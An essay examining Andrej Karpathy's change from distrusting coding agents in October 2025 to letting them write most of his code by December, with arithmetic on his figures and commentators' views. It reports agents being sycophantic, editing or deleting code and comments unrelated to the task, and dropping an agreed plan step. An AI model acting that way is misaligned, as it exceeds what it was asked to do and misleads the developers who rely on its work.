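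An agent that can control a browser can catch faults in a web page that tests may miss, such as a button that does nothing when clicked. From 18 December, Claude Code users could have the agent write a page in the terminal and then try it in Chrome, where it could read error messages, network requests and the browser's internal description of the page. Codex's cloud version had been able to open a browser and inspect its own work since September, and Google's new coding program, Antigravity, gave agents an editor, a terminal and a browser from the start. Browser control would have helped Karpathy with nanochat's chat page, but not much with its training code.

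The code editor Cursor benefited from other companies' models. Google made Gemini 3 Pro available in Cursor, and Anthropic's announcement of Opus 4.5 quotes an early customer who found it a notable improvement over earlier Claude models in the editor. OpenAI worked with Cursor and other coding companies to improve GPT-5.1's code quality and how well it followed directions. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, also began building its own models in 2025, partly because its model suppliers had become competitors.

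### Which releases fit his account?

Karpathy named Claude and Codex when he described his switch from 80% manual and autocomplete coding in November to 80% agent coding in December, but he didn't credit the switch to any one model. Judging only by release dates, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fit best, because both came out in the second half of November, in time to affect all of December.

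Opus 4.5 was available for only seven days in November. If Karpathy coded at an even pace, using no agents before 24 November and only agents from that day on, agents would have done 7/30, or 23%, of his work that month. His estimate is therefore compatible with a sudden switch when Opus came out. A complete switch to Codex-Max on 19 November would have given agents 40% of the month's work, more than he estimated, although he could have adopted it gradually.

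GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, too late to start a change at the beginning of the month. If agents had done 20% of his coding through 10 December and all of it after that, their share for the month would have been (10 × 0.2 + 21) / 31, or 74%, which is below his rough figure of 80%. The same calculation for GPT-5.2-Codex gives 56%. But this comparison treats the 80% as an average for December. If he meant the level he had reached by the end of the month, the change could also have begun on 11 December.

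The December models could also have strengthened a change already under way. Peter Steinberger, who created the document software PSPDFKit, called the step from GPT-5 and 5.1 to 5.2 "massive", according to LeadDev. Claude Code's connection to Chrome arrived only on 18 December. In January, Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for office work, and added Claude Code to its standard team subscription. Both came after the month in which Karpathy said he had switched.

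The earlier releases are harder to rule out by date, because Karpathy could have first tried GPT-5.1 seriously in December or found a better way of instructing a model he already had. The engineer Liz Fong-Jones told LeadDev that people had learned to use the models more effectively and that the tools around them had improved. But in February 2026 Karpathy credited the models, citing their higher quality, "long-term coherence and tenacity". He again placed the change "specifically this last December".

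## What did he say between November 2025 and January 2026?

Karpathy commented on coding and AI four times between mid-November and late January, but he reported that agents had taken over most of his own coding only in the last statement. In November he explained why models improve faster at some tasks than at others. On 19 December he praised Claude Code in a review of the year, and a week later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. The last statement was a long post on X on 26 January, in which he gave the 80/20 figures.

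### The November post on verifiability

In *Verifiability*, Karpathy (2025) asked how to predict which jobs AI will automate. He thought the best predictor for the computers of the 1980s was whether someone could specify the work as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping, because a programmer could then write that procedure down. He argued that the best predictor for neural networks is whether a computer can check the result, because a model can then practise the task.

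He set three conditions for practice: the model must be able to start again after each attempt, it must be able to make many attempts, and an automatic process must reward each one. Willison (2025) quoted this passage on his blog on 16 November.

Adding the `--quiet` option to the photo program meets all three conditions if a developer has written tests for it. Suppose a training program gives a model this task eight times. Attempt *i* earns a reward *rᵢ* of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. One common method then compares each attempt with the average:

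*Aᵢ* = *rᵢ* − (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*₈) / 8

If three of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.375, so each passing attempt scores +0.625 and each failing one −0.375. The training program adjusts the model's weights to make the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely, without needing an example solution. But if all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

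Karpathy expected rapid progress in tasks such as code and mathematics, possibly beyond the best human experts. He expected slower progress in creative and strategic work, and in tasks that combine knowledge of the world with context and common sense.

By Karpathy's argument, models should have improved faster at programming tasks he could check exactly, such as nanochat's tokenizer, than at tasks like organizing the training code clearly.

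He published the post about a week before Claude Opus 4.5 came out, so he wasn't reacting to that model. He also didn't mention how well agents worked for him.

### The year in review

In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) returned to this kind of training, which researchers call reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, and credited it with most of the year's progress. He wrote that models had stayed about the same size while the companies trained them for much longer on tasks with automatic checks. He placed the obvious turning point early in the year, at the release of OpenAI's o3, and did not single out any of the November models.

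The same training had made him distrust benchmarks. A benchmark needs an automatic way to mark answers, so a company can build similar tasks and train its model on them. The model's score then rises more than its general ability does. "Training on the test set is a new art form", he wrote. When he said in January that agents had improved, he cited no benchmark scores and relied on his own experience.

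He called Claude Code the "first convincing demonstration of what an LLM Agent looks like" because it combined reasoning and tool use in a loop to work on longer problems. He also liked that it ran on the user's own computer, where it could use the programs, data and settings already there, and the user could watch it work.

Karpathy thought OpenAI was wrong to concentrate on agents that ran in the cloud, in isolated environments that users started from ChatGPT. OpenAI had offered a command-line version of Codex since April, so his complaint was about its priorities. Large groups of agents in the cloud felt to him like the "AGI endgame", but for now models were brilliant at some things and poor at others, so he considered it more sensible to run agents "hand in hand with developers".

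In a section on vibe coding, Karpathy wrote that in 2025 AI had crossed the threshold needed to build impressive programs from plain English. He had vibe coded several small apps that year, including menugen, which makes pictures of the dishes on a restaurant menu. He also had a model write entire apps just to find a single bug, then threw them away. He wrote that code had become "free, ephemeral, malleable, discardable after single use".

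He also said he had vibe coded nanochat's tokenizer. In October he had told Patel only that a model wrote some of it. The tokenizer was part of a project he cared about, but most of his other examples were demonstrations or throwaway tools. He did not write that agents had taken over his main work, although according to his January account that change was well under way.

Karpathy found the models both much smarter and much dumber than he had expected. He doubted that the industry had realised even 10% of their potential at their present level of ability. A week later he made a similar point about himself.

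### "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer"

On 26 December, Karpathy wrote on X that programmers were contributing less and less of the code themselves. He sensed that he "could be 10X more powerful" if he properly combined what had become available over roughly the past year. Failing to do so felt like a "skill issue", gaming slang for a problem that is the player's own fault. A copy of the post saved in *Andrej Karpathy on the Evolving Programmer Landscape* (Weichart, 2026) shows 16 million views.

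Karpathy felt that the tenfold gain might be possible, but he hadn't measured it and was complaining that he hadn't achieved it. He was also referring to a year of new tools, so the post is weak evidence for the effect of any model released that November or December.

He listed more than a dozen things that programmers now had to understand, on top of what they already needed to know. Some were parts of the harness, such as sub-agents, permissions and memory, and others were ways of extending it, such as hooks, skills and the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set point, for instance to run the tests after every edit. A skill is a set of written instructions that the agent loads when a task requires them. MCP is a standard way to connect a model to other software, such as a web browser or a database.

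If the owner of the photo program adds a hook that runs the tests, the agent sees any failures even when it would otherwise have stopped without checking. A programmer who doesn't know about hooks may conclude that the agent is careless.

Karpathy described models as "fundamentally stochastic, fallible, unintelligible and changing", so besides learning the features, a programmer must work out when to trust them and revise that judgement with every new version. A compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, is more predictable because it normally does the same thing each time with the same input. Karpathy compared the situation to receiving a "powerful alien tool" without a manual, while an earthquake shook the profession.

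### The exchange with Boris Cherny

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, replied the same day that he felt this way most weeks. He wrote that he sometimes started on a problem by hand and had to remind himself that Claude could probably do it. *Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces his whole reply.

His example was a memory leak in Claude Code, a fault in which a program keeps memory it no longer needs. Cherny began in the traditional way, by connecting a profiler, a tool that records what a program does as it runs. He then used the app, paused the recording and looked through its memory use by hand. A colleague working on the same fault asked Claude to save a copy of everything in memory and search it for objects that shouldn't still be there. Claude found the cause on the first attempt and submitted a fix.

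Cherny found that he had to readjust his expectations of the models every month or two. He concluded that new colleagues, even recent graduates, could sometimes use the models most effectively because they hadn't formed assumptions from older models. Business Insider's *The guy who coined 'vibe coding' now says he's never felt more* (2025) reported this as good news for people starting their careers. Cherny's point about old assumptions could also apply to Karpathy, who had judged agents in October after trying them "a few times" on nanochat.

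The leak is a favourable example for Cherny's argument because a model can read a huge memory file without getting bored, and the team could confirm the fix by checking whether the program still used too much memory. It is weaker evidence about work where a good answer is hard to recognise.

Cherny also wrote that he had just gone a month without opening an IDE, an editor for writing, running and debugging code. In that time, Opus 4.5 had written about 200 pull requests (sets of changes submitted for inclusion in a project) for him. Soon afterwards he gave exact figures for the previous thirty days, which Willison also quoted. He had landed 259 pull requests, which added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000, and Claude Code had written every line.

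That is between eight and nine pull requests a day, averaging about 300 added or removed lines each. A few very large changes may account for much of that average. *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* cautions that many of the pull requests might have been only a few lines long, and notes that Cherny had an obvious incentive to promote his own product. The figures also don't measure how much Claude Code improved. The project grew by only about 2,000 lines, and replacing another 38,000 may or may not have made it better.

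He added that Claude could run for hours or days using "Stop hooks", which run a check when the agent is about to finish and can send it back to work if, for example, a test still fails. He said that a year earlier Claude had worked for seconds or minutes at a time and had struggled to write correct terminal commands.

Karpathy answered Cherny's first reply by saying his experience had been similar. He compared the agent to a weapon that "shoots pellets or sometimes even misfires", but once in a while, when he held it just right, "a powerful beam of laser erupts and melts your problem".

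In December, Karpathy described agents as unreliable, with occasional spectacular successes, but in January he wrote that they had done most of his coding in December. Both accounts can be true, because a programmer can send most routine changes through an agent and still find that it rarely solves a hard problem in one go.

### The 80/20 figures

In *LLM Coding Notes*, posted on 26 January, Karpathy (2026) described several weeks of heavy coding with Claude. He wrote that in November he had done roughly 80% of his coding by hand or with autocomplete and had left the other 20% to agents. By December the agents' share was 80%, and the rest consisted of his own edits and touch-ups. He attributed the change to the latest improvement in the models. He added that the new way of working was especially useful once he had adapted to it, configured it, and learned what it could and couldn't do.

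Agents already did a fifth of his coding in November, so he hadn't given them up after his failed attempts to use them on nanochat. In December, they did four fifths, and the remaining fifth was his own corrections to their work.

Some press accounts left autocomplete out of the comparison. The Decoder described the November share as manual coding, and Fortune (2026) described it as work he did himself. Fortune also reported that in March he told the podcast No Priors that he had probably not typed a line of code since December, which implies even less hand editing than his January figures did.

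Karpathy didn't specify whether he was counting lines, changes or hours, and the choice can change the percentages a great deal. If an agent writes 400 lines in ten minutes, and he then spends forty minutes reading them and adding 100 lines of his own, the agent has written 80% of the lines but accounts for only 20% of the time. His figures give a rough idea of who wrote the code, but not of how much time he saved.

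He called this the biggest change to his basic way of coding in about two decades of programming, and it had taken only a few weeks. He was now mostly programming in English, "a bit sheepishly telling the LLM what code to write". He admitted that this hurt his ego a little, but he found the ability to change software in large steps too useful to give up. He expected that something similar was happening to "well into double digit percent" of engineers, but gave no source for that estimate.

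### The faults he still found

In the same post, Karpathy criticised two popular claims, that programmers no longer needed an IDE and that they should run swarms of agents. He called both "too much for right now". A user called nadis copied this part of the post into the Hacker News discussion started by bigwheels (2026). Karpathy advised anyone with code they cared about to watch the models "like a hawk, in a nice large IDE on the side".

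The models' errors had been mainly simple syntax errors, which break the rules of the programming language. Now they were conceptual errors of the kind he would expect from "a slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev". These are harder to catch, because a program with a syntax error usually won't run, while a program based on a misunderstanding may run and still do the wrong thing.

Most often, the models made an assumption on the user's behalf and carried on without checking it. Suppose the owner asks an agent to make the photo program sort old scans into its dated folders, but the scans don't record when the pictures were taken. The agent might use the date the scanner saved each file. The program would then put a 1974 wedding in a 2019 folder without any error message. One question to the owner would prevent this, but Karpathy complained that the models didn't ask for clarification.

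He also complained that the agents didn't point out inconsistencies, explain the tradeoffs between choices, or object when they should, and that they were "still a little too sycophantic", or too eager to please. For example, if the owner asks the agent to delete each photo from the camera straight after copying it, the agent should suggest checking the copy first, as a good colleague would.

Karpathy also said the models overcomplicated code and left unused parts behind. They would write something inefficient and fragile in 1,000 lines. When he asked whether they couldn't just do it another way, they would reply "of course!" and cut it to 100 lines.

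So the agent could write the shorter version but hadn't done so on its own. Karpathy got it because he read the code and could think of a better design. Someone who only ran the program would have kept all 1,000 lines. The agent's instant agreement is also less reassuring than it seems, because a model that is too agreeable may agree just as fast when the user's idea is worse than its own.

Karpathy said the agents sometimes changed or removed comments and code unrelated to the task because they disliked them or didn't understand them well enough. These faults persisted despite his attempts to prevent them with a few simple instructions in CLAUDE.md, a file that Claude Code reads at the start of each session. Plan Mode helped, but he wanted a lighter version to use during ordinary work.

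A plan doesn't guarantee the result either. In the discussion under *Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, one programmer described asking Claude Code to restore a user's session after a lost connection. The agent kept planning to update the user's screen immediately on reconnection, which would have lost the result of a task that was still running. The programmer suggested queuing the update behind that task, and the agent wrote this into its plan correctly but left it out of the code. When the tests failed, it added an update after every task instead, and it corrected the mistake only after the programmer told it to reread the plan.

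### His set-up

Karpathy kept "a small few" Claude Code sessions open on the left of his screen, in windows or tabs of the terminal program Ghostty. He kept an IDE open on the right to read the code and edit it by hand.

The two halves suit the division of labour in his December figures. He can describe a task in one session and, while the agent works on it, read what another session has finished. If he finds a wrong assumption, he can correct the agent or fix the line himself in the editor.

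How fast Karpathy can review code limits how many agent sessions are useful to him. If an agent takes ten minutes to do a job and he takes five to review it, two agents keep him fully occupied, and a third would only add unread code. Cherny had given up his IDE by then, but Karpathy kept his because he didn't trust the agents' work without checking it.

Despite all the faults, Karpathy called the change "a net huge improvement". He found it very difficult to imagine going back to coding by hand.

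### What he valued

The agents' persistence impressed him. They never got tired or discouraged, and kept trying things long after a person would have put the problem aside. He called it a "feel the AGI" moment to watch an agent struggle with something and succeed thirty minutes later. It made him think stamina limits a lot of human work. An agent that never gives up can also spend half an hour pursuing a wrong assumption, which is one more reason to watch it.

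He didn't know how to measure the speedup from the agents. He felt much faster at work he would have done anyway, but he thought the main effect was that he did more. He could now write programs that hadn't been worth the trouble before, and others that required knowledge he lacked.

Suppose a small tool would save him one hour in total but take four hours to write by hand. He wouldn't write it. If an agent cuts his own effort to half an hour, the tool is worth building and saves him half an hour overall. Calling this an eightfold productivity gain would overstate it, because he would never have spent four hours writing the tool. If he builds many such tools, he may do more useful work without finishing any earlier in the day.

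Programming had also become more fun, which he hadn't expected. The agents removed much of the drudgery and left him the creative part. He got stuck less often and had more courage to try things, since there was almost always a way to make progress. But he had seen other people react the opposite way, and he expected agents to divide engineers who had mainly liked writing code from those who had mainly liked building things.

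### A simple version first, then a fast one

Karpathy's main practical advice on giving an agent a task was "Don't tell it what to do, give it success criteria and watch it go", which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Code #4*. A programmer can have the agent write tests first and then make them pass, or connect it to a browser so that it can see whether a web page works. A programmer can also start with a simple program that is very likely correct, then ask the agent to make it faster without changing what it does.

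Suppose the owner of the photo program wants it to find duplicate pictures, including copies with different names. The work could go as follows.

1. The owner asks the agent for the simplest possible version. It compares every file with every other file, byte by byte, and lists the pairs that match. The code is only a few lines long, so the owner can read it and see that it is right.
2. This version is slow. For *n* files it makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 49,995,000 for a collection of 10,000 photos. At a thousandth of a second each, they take about 14 hours.
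3. The agent writes a test that fills small folders with random files, some of them copies under new names. It runs the simple version and the new version on each folder and compares their lists. A folder of 200 files needs only 19,900 comparisons, or about 20 seconds.
4. The owner sets the criteria. The two lists must always be identical, and the new version must get through 10,000 photos in less than five minutes.
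5. The agent first tries comparing only the beginning of each file. This is fast, but the test fails, because two photos from the same camera can begin with the same information. The agent reads the failure message and tries again.
6. Next it calculates a hash for each file, a short code that depends on the whole content. Identical files always have the same hash, so the program needs to compare only the few files whose hashes match. If each hash takes a hundredth of a second, 10,000 of them take 100 seconds. The lists agree and the loop ends.

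The owner didn't need to know about hashes. The simple version gives the correct answer for any folder, so the agent can create any number of tests. The task also meets the three conditions from Karpathy's November post: the agent can start again, make many attempts and get an automatic verdict on each. Here, though, the verdict only goes into the prompt and doesn't change the model's weights.

The method depends on the quality of the tests. If none of the random folders had contained two different photos with the same beginning, the agent could have stopped at step 5 with a program that treats different photos as duplicates, and the owner might then delete one of them. The criteria also don't cover the code's length or clarity, so the agent could meet them with 1,000 lines, and someone still has to read the result.

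### Fading skills and a flood of slop

Karpathy had noticed that he was "slowly starting to atrophy" in his ability to write code by hand. He thought that writing and reading code draw on different mental abilities. Writing requires recalling many small details, mostly of syntax, while reading only requires recognising them. He therefore believed that people could review code well even if they struggled to write it.

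His way of working depends on this being true, because he relies on reading the code to catch the agents' mistakes. It is plausible for details of syntax. But he noticed that 1,000 lines could be 100 because he could think of the shorter design, a skill he had learned over two decades of writing programs. He could not tell from a few weeks with agents how long that judgement lasts without practice, or how a beginner would acquire it.

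He also liked the phrase "comprehension debt", which describes the growing gap between the code in a project and what its owner understands. He admitted that it was "very tempting to just move on" when a model's first attempt seemed to work.

He was bracing for 2026 to be the year of the "slopacolypse", a flood of low-quality AI output in code repositories, newsletters, scientific preprints and social media. He also expected real improvements, alongside more "AI hype productivity theater", in which people make a show of how much they produce with AI. People can't tell this theater from real improvement by counting lines of code or pull requests.

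He ended his notes with several questions he couldn't answer. He asked whether the gap between average and outstanding engineers would grow, which he thought quite possible. He asked whether generalists would increasingly outperform specialists, since models were much better at filling in details than at overall strategy. He also wondered what coding with models would feel like in the future, and suggested playing strategy games or music as comparisons.

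### The "threshold of coherence"

Karpathy concluded that agents, especially Claude and Codex, had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence around December 2025". He thought this had caused a "phase shift in software engineering". He didn't define coherence, but he probably meant that an agent could now work on a long task without losing track of what it was doing.

Gradual improvement in the models can produce a threshold like this. Suppose a job takes fifty steps, and the agent fails if it makes one mistake that it doesn't notice. If it completes 98% of steps without such a mistake, it finishes 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, of such jobs. At 99.5%, it finishes 78%. A programmer would probably do the job by hand in the first case and give it to the agent in the second, although the agent's success rate per step has risen by only 1.5 percentage points.

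Karpathy wrote that the models' intelligence now felt "quite a bit ahead of all the rest of it", by which he meant the tools and knowledge that agents can connect to, the way organisations work, and how widely people had adopted the technology. Code review is one example, because if ten programmers each submitted eight pull requests a day, a rate based on Cherny's figures, their team would have to review 400 in a five-day week. Karpathy expected 2026 to be a "high energy year" as the industry adjusted.

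## How far do the two accounts contradict each other?

Karpathy reversed his opinion of coding agents between October and January, but he kept most of his complaints about them. The table compares what he told Patel and posted in October with what he posted on 26 January.

| Subject | October 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for his own code | "Not net useful" on nanochat, with two exceptions | "A net huge improvement" | Reversed |
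| Requests in English | "Annoying", because of all the typing | His main way of working | Reversed |
| Autocomplete | His "sweet spot" | Part of the 80% in November, no mention for December | No longer central |
| Kinds of error | Misread code, outdated functions | Wrong assumptions, "subtle conceptual errors" | Mostly the same |
| Bloat | Longer and more complicated code | 1,000 lines where 100 would do | The same |
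| Supervision | He wanted an agent that asked when unsure | He watched agents "like a hawk" | Still close |
| Employee-like agents | About a decade away | No forecast | Not withdrawn |

### What he reversed

In January Karpathy used nearly the same phrase as in October, but with the opposite meaning. ShiftMag's *Andrej Karpathy Admits Software Development Has Changed for Good* quotes him as writing that the power to change software in large "code actions" was "just too net useful". Both times he was weighing the benefits of agents against the trouble they cause, so the two statements contradict each other directly if he was doing similar work both times.

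Karpathy's change of mind about English has a simpler explanation. His October complaint about typing in English makes most sense for small changes. A request to find duplicate photos takes only a few sentences and can replace hours of work. Once he could trust agents with larger jobs, typing in English was worth the trouble, even if autocomplete was still faster for a single line.

He had also changed his mind about what he wanted. In October he objected to agents making large changes because he wanted to understand the code and learn from it, but in January the large changes were what appealed to him. He seems to have accepted that he would learn less, and he admitted that his ability to write code by hand was already fading.

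### What stayed the same

Karpathy wrote in January that the models' mistakes had "changed a lot" and were no longer simple syntax errors, in a passage that a reader copied into the discussion bigwheels started. But in October he hadn't complained to Patel about syntax errors, and his main example, the agents' insistence on DDP, was already a conceptual error. The clearest omission from his January list is the use of outdated functions, which he had complained about in October, but he didn't say that agents had stopped using them.

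The same faults can lead to opposite verdicts if they become less frequent. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand. With an agent, describing the job and reading the result take 20 minutes. If the result is unusable, the programmer throws it away and spends the hour after all. When the agent fails at a share *p* of such jobs, the average time in minutes is:

20 + 60*p*

If the agent fails at 80% of the tasks, the average task takes 68 minutes and using the agent wastes time. If it fails at 30%, the average is 38 minutes and the agent saves more than a third of the working time. A programmer could complain about the same mistakes in both cases. Karpathy described his agents' errors without counting them, so his two lists can't show how much the error rate fell.

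He also began to rely on agents before they behaved as he had asked. In January they still made assumptions without checking with him, and he made up for this by reading their code.

His ten-year forecast also concerned other gaps, such as continual learning and the ability to operate ordinary programs through the screen. He reported no progress on these in January. An agent's persistence would be useful in an employee too, so he may have shortened his estimate, but the post doesn't give one. A sudden improvement in coding is also compatible with the October forecast, because he had expected agents to keep improving throughout the decade.

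### Two meanings of "agent"

The Decoder began its report on the January post with the October quotation "they just don't work", under a headline claiming that Karpathy had called agents useless. But he said this while explaining why an agent couldn't yet replace Patel's employees. Less than a minute earlier, he had praised Claude and Codex as tools he used daily.

The day after Patel's interview came out, Willison wrote in a note that Karpathy was using a different definition of agents from his own. Willison agreed that agents able to replace a person and learn on the job wouldn't arrive in 2025. But he wrote that coding agents that were really good at running tools in a loop were "here already".

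The 80% figure from January describes an agent in Willison's sense. Karpathy chose the tasks, watched the agent and corrected the result. An employer would expect an intern to remember last week's corrections and to need less watching over time. An agent can write most of a programmer's code without meeting either expectation, so "they just don't work" and "80% agent coding" could both be true at the same time.

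This removes the contradiction only for that quotation. On 13 October, Karpathy had been almost as harsh about Claude and Codex as coding tools. In a reply that a reader copied to Hacker News, he said they "just didn't work well enough at all" on nanochat. That is the right statement to compare with the January post, because it concerns programming under his own supervision.

### Why the reversal is real all the same

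Karpathy later described the change as a sharp break. On 25 February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post that Willison (2026) quoted the next day. He was writing about coding agents in general, so neither the meaning of "agent" nor the peculiarities of nanochat can explain the contrast.

Karpathy's example was a dashboard for analysing video from his home cameras. gu-log's *Programming is Becoming Unrecognizable* (2026) quotes his request, which is under 60 words. He gave the agent the login details for his DGX Spark, a small computer for running AI models. He asked it to install a video-interpretation model, measure the model's performance, build a basic web page, test everything and write a report. The agent worked for about 30 minutes, ran into several problems, looked up solutions online and finished without his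 help. He said the same job would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

The dashboard is good evidence that an agent could now complete a long series of steps alone, but weaker evidence of how well agents handle code like nanochat's. Installing published software and building a simple web page are common tasks with many examples online, and failed steps are usually obvious. Karpathy had already recommended agents for routine code in October, though he hadn't described handing over a whole project of this kind.

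He also kept some of his reservations. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* quotes him as saying that agents still needed "high-level direction, judgement, taste, oversight", along with hints and ideas. According to gu-log, he thought they worked best on well-specified tasks with checkable results. The tokenizer, one of his exceptions in October, was a task of that kind.

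But his ideas about supervision were still changing. In January he had called the enthusiasm for swarms of agents "too much for right now". A month later he recommended a long-running agent that managed several others in parallel. Answering a reply to the February post, he said the goal was to put agents into longer loops and "remove yourself as the bottleneck". That is hard to combine with watching every change like a hawk, unless tests do much of the checking.

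The February post also contradicts his earlier accounts by making the old agents sound worse than he had said they were. If they "basically didn't work" before December, it is odd that they did 20% of his coding in November and that he had kept their work on nanochat's report and tokenizer. Dubach reports in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that he was milder in a 2026 interview with the investment firm Sequoia, where he called the earlier tools "kind of helpful". Karpathy did qualify the February statement, using "basically" twice and warning of "a number of asterisks", although Gu-log thought it had no qualifiers. He may have judged the older agents more harshly once he was used to better ones. The October remarks are better evidence of how the agents seemed to him at the time.

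### What does the 80% measure?

The figure is a rough estimate with no stated unit. The December shares are also exactly the November shares reversed, which suggests that he was describing an impression rather than a measurement.

The unit matters a great deal. Suppose a programmer spends 30 hours of a week on three jobs and has an agent write the first version of each:

| Job | Agent's lines | Programmer's lines | Hours instructing the agent | Hours reading and editing |
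|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 1,000 | 50 | 2 | 3 |
| Tests | 500 | 50 | 2 | 4 |
| Training routine | 100 | 300 | 5 | 14 |
| Total | 1,600 | 400 | 9 | 21 |

The agent has written 80% of the 2,000 lines, and most of the code for two of the three jobs (67%). But the programmer has spent only 9 of the 30 hours (30%) instructing it. The training routine took 19 hours and makes up a fifth of the code. The programmer could honestly report 80%, 67% or 30% as the agent's share of the coding.

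Counting lines also gives an agent a higher share when its code is needlessly long. If the agent had done the same work in 800 lines instead of 1,600, its share would have been 67% (800 of 1,200 lines) rather than 80%.

The agents' share can also rise without the programmer writing less by hand. Someone who writes 400 lines in a November week while agents write 100 has written 80% of the code. If that person writes another 400 lines in a December week while agents write 1,600, the person's share falls to 20%. This may be part of what happened to Karpathy, who said the main effect of agents was that he did more. But he described the remaining 20% in December as edits and touch-ups, so the kind of work he did by hand had changed even if the amount had not.

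Autocomplete makes the November figure harder to interpret. Karpathy combined it with hand typing and didn't say how much of the text it had supplied. If autocomplete wrote a share *a* of that 80%, models wrote this share of all his code in November:

0.2 + 0.8*a*

If *a* is one half, the result is 60%. The share of code from a model would then have risen from 60% to about 80%, much less than the share from agents, which rose from 20% to 80%.

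When Karpathy repeated the figures in March, he left out autocomplete and spoke only of writing code himself or delegating it to agents. In the same interview he said he had hardly typed a line since December, which doesn't fit well with editing a fifth of the code by hand. Ma (2026) reported in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* that the trend had continued after December, which could explain the difference. Karpathy may also have begun to ask agents to make the small corrections.

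Cherny's claims about his own work are easier to interpret because he specified a unit, the pull request. He said he had submitted 22 pull requests on one day and 27 the day before, and that Claude had written all the code in them.

The software engineer Addy Osmani quotes Cherny's numbers in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, where he also changes the meaning of Karpathy's percentage from the share of code an agent writes to how close a project is to being finished. Osmani had previously written about a "70% problem", in which AI takes a project 70% of the way to completion and leaves the rest to people. He suggests that this figure may now be 80% or higher for some projects. The two measures are different, because an agent could write 80% of the lines in a program that still needs months of work.

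Osmani's caution about the type of project is more useful. He had also passed 80% on new side projects, but he found large existing programs very different, especially those a team worked on. An agent in an established program has to follow unwritten rules, while the owner of a new personal project can accept the agent's way of organizing the code.

Karpathy didn't name the projects behind his December figure. They may have been as demanding as nanochat, or they may have included more of the small apps and tools that agents already handled well. In the second case, some of the rise from 20% to 80% would reflect a change in his work rather than in the agents.

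Karpathy made his closest comparison on the same code on 6 February, in a discussion about using agents to speed up nanochat. gu-log's *Karpathy's Honest Take* (2026) reports that he had "basically failed" to get agents to improve it on their own, but found them "still incredibly net useful" for well-defined tasks under his supervision. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 only the day before, so he probably based much of that opinion on the models he was using in December and January.

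## How did commentators read the change?

Most commentators accepted Karpathy's account of his own work but disagreed about what caused the change. Some credited the November models, while others thought programmers were only now learning to use tools they already had. Still others doubted that his experience would carry over to large, old programs, or had heard similar reports too often to be impressed.

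### A line the models crossed

The Decoder read the January post as evidence of how fast the technology had advanced in a few months. It mentioned two engineers with similar experiences, one at OpenAI who no longer wrote code by hand and one at Google who reported major productivity gains. The OpenAI engineer also expected companies to lose track of what was in their own code.

Willison (2026) explained the change on 4 January, three weeks before Karpathy's post. He wrote that models sometimes get "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", after which they can solve many harder coding problems. By this account, the models only had to make slightly fewer mistakes on long jobs.

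Rob Wiblin gave much the same explanation in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in July. He said companies had trained their best models with more data and computing power, and he knew of no new idea behind the agents' success. The chance of a mistake at each step, he said, had fallen until delegating a well-specified task was faster than doing it yourself.

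Martin Fowler used Willison's phrase in *November Inflection* and gave most of the credit to Opus 4.5 combined with Claude Code. He also quoted Adam Tornhill, who wrote his last line of code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades of programming, and didn't realise at the time that it was his last.

Gergely Orosz, a former engineer at Uber and Microsoft, described his experience in The Pragmatic Engineer's *When AI writes almost all code, what happens to software engineering?* (2026). Over the winter break he had built features for his newsletter's website that he had put off for months, such as group subscriptions for large companies. With Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, he got a few hundred lines into production by describing what he wanted, reviewing the result and checking that the tests passed. He then did the same from his phone while travelling. He called it a step change, though he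 admitted that the work on his phone was low-risk and that automated tests covered all the business logic. In February, Orosz reported in *The Future of Software Engineering with AI* (2026) that Fowler and another veteran, Kent Beck, had never seen the industry shift so fast.

The timing is a problem for all these accounts, because people got better tools and free time together. Fowler himself pointed out that the Christmas break gave people who were usually too busy a couple of weeks to try the new models. Many spent that time on small projects of their own, where agents do best. An engineer who had never had time to try Sonnet 4.5 properly might have been almost as impressed by it as by the newer models.

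Some people noticed the change before the holidays. In Anthropic's *Q&A* with Spotify, a Spotify engineer recalled Cherny telling him in about September that nobody would be using an IDE by the end of the year. The engineer thought this was crazy and would have guessed two years, but two months later he had stopped using an IDE. Anthropic hand-picked this example for a customer page that promotes Claude.

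A commenter under *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* looked for a sudden change in METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. He had Gemini 3 Flash write a standard statistical test that tries every possible date for a change in the trend and checks whether the best candidate fits better than chance would explain. The test found a change at Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the doubling time fell from about eight months to about five (*p* ≈ 0.03), and none after that. This is consistent with Willison's view that the November models were incremental improvements. But the data contained very few models from November or later, and such a test can hardly detect a change in the last few points.

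Willison still counted November 2025 as a turning point in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), published on the first anniversary of Opus 4.5. He now paired Opus 4.5 with the GPT-5.1 models, which did come out that month, instead of GPT-5.2. Before Opus 4.5, he wrote, he had to correct Claude Code so often that it didn't clearly save him time, but with Opus 4.5 the first result was generally right. This is the same test as Karpathy's "net useful". In his September keynote, *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026), Willison had described the improvement as going from "often make mistakes" to "reliable enough to use on a day-to-day basis".

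By then he had added two more turning points. One came in June and July, with models such as Claude Fable 5, which could solve a problem by brute force if he gave them a goal and the right tools. The other came in September and October, when models became good at 3D modelling and making games. He couldn't decide whether Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, was a fourth. If turning points come every few months, December 2025 looks more like the moment when fairly steady progress reached the kind of work Willison and Karpathy did every day than like a unique break.

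### The coding overhang

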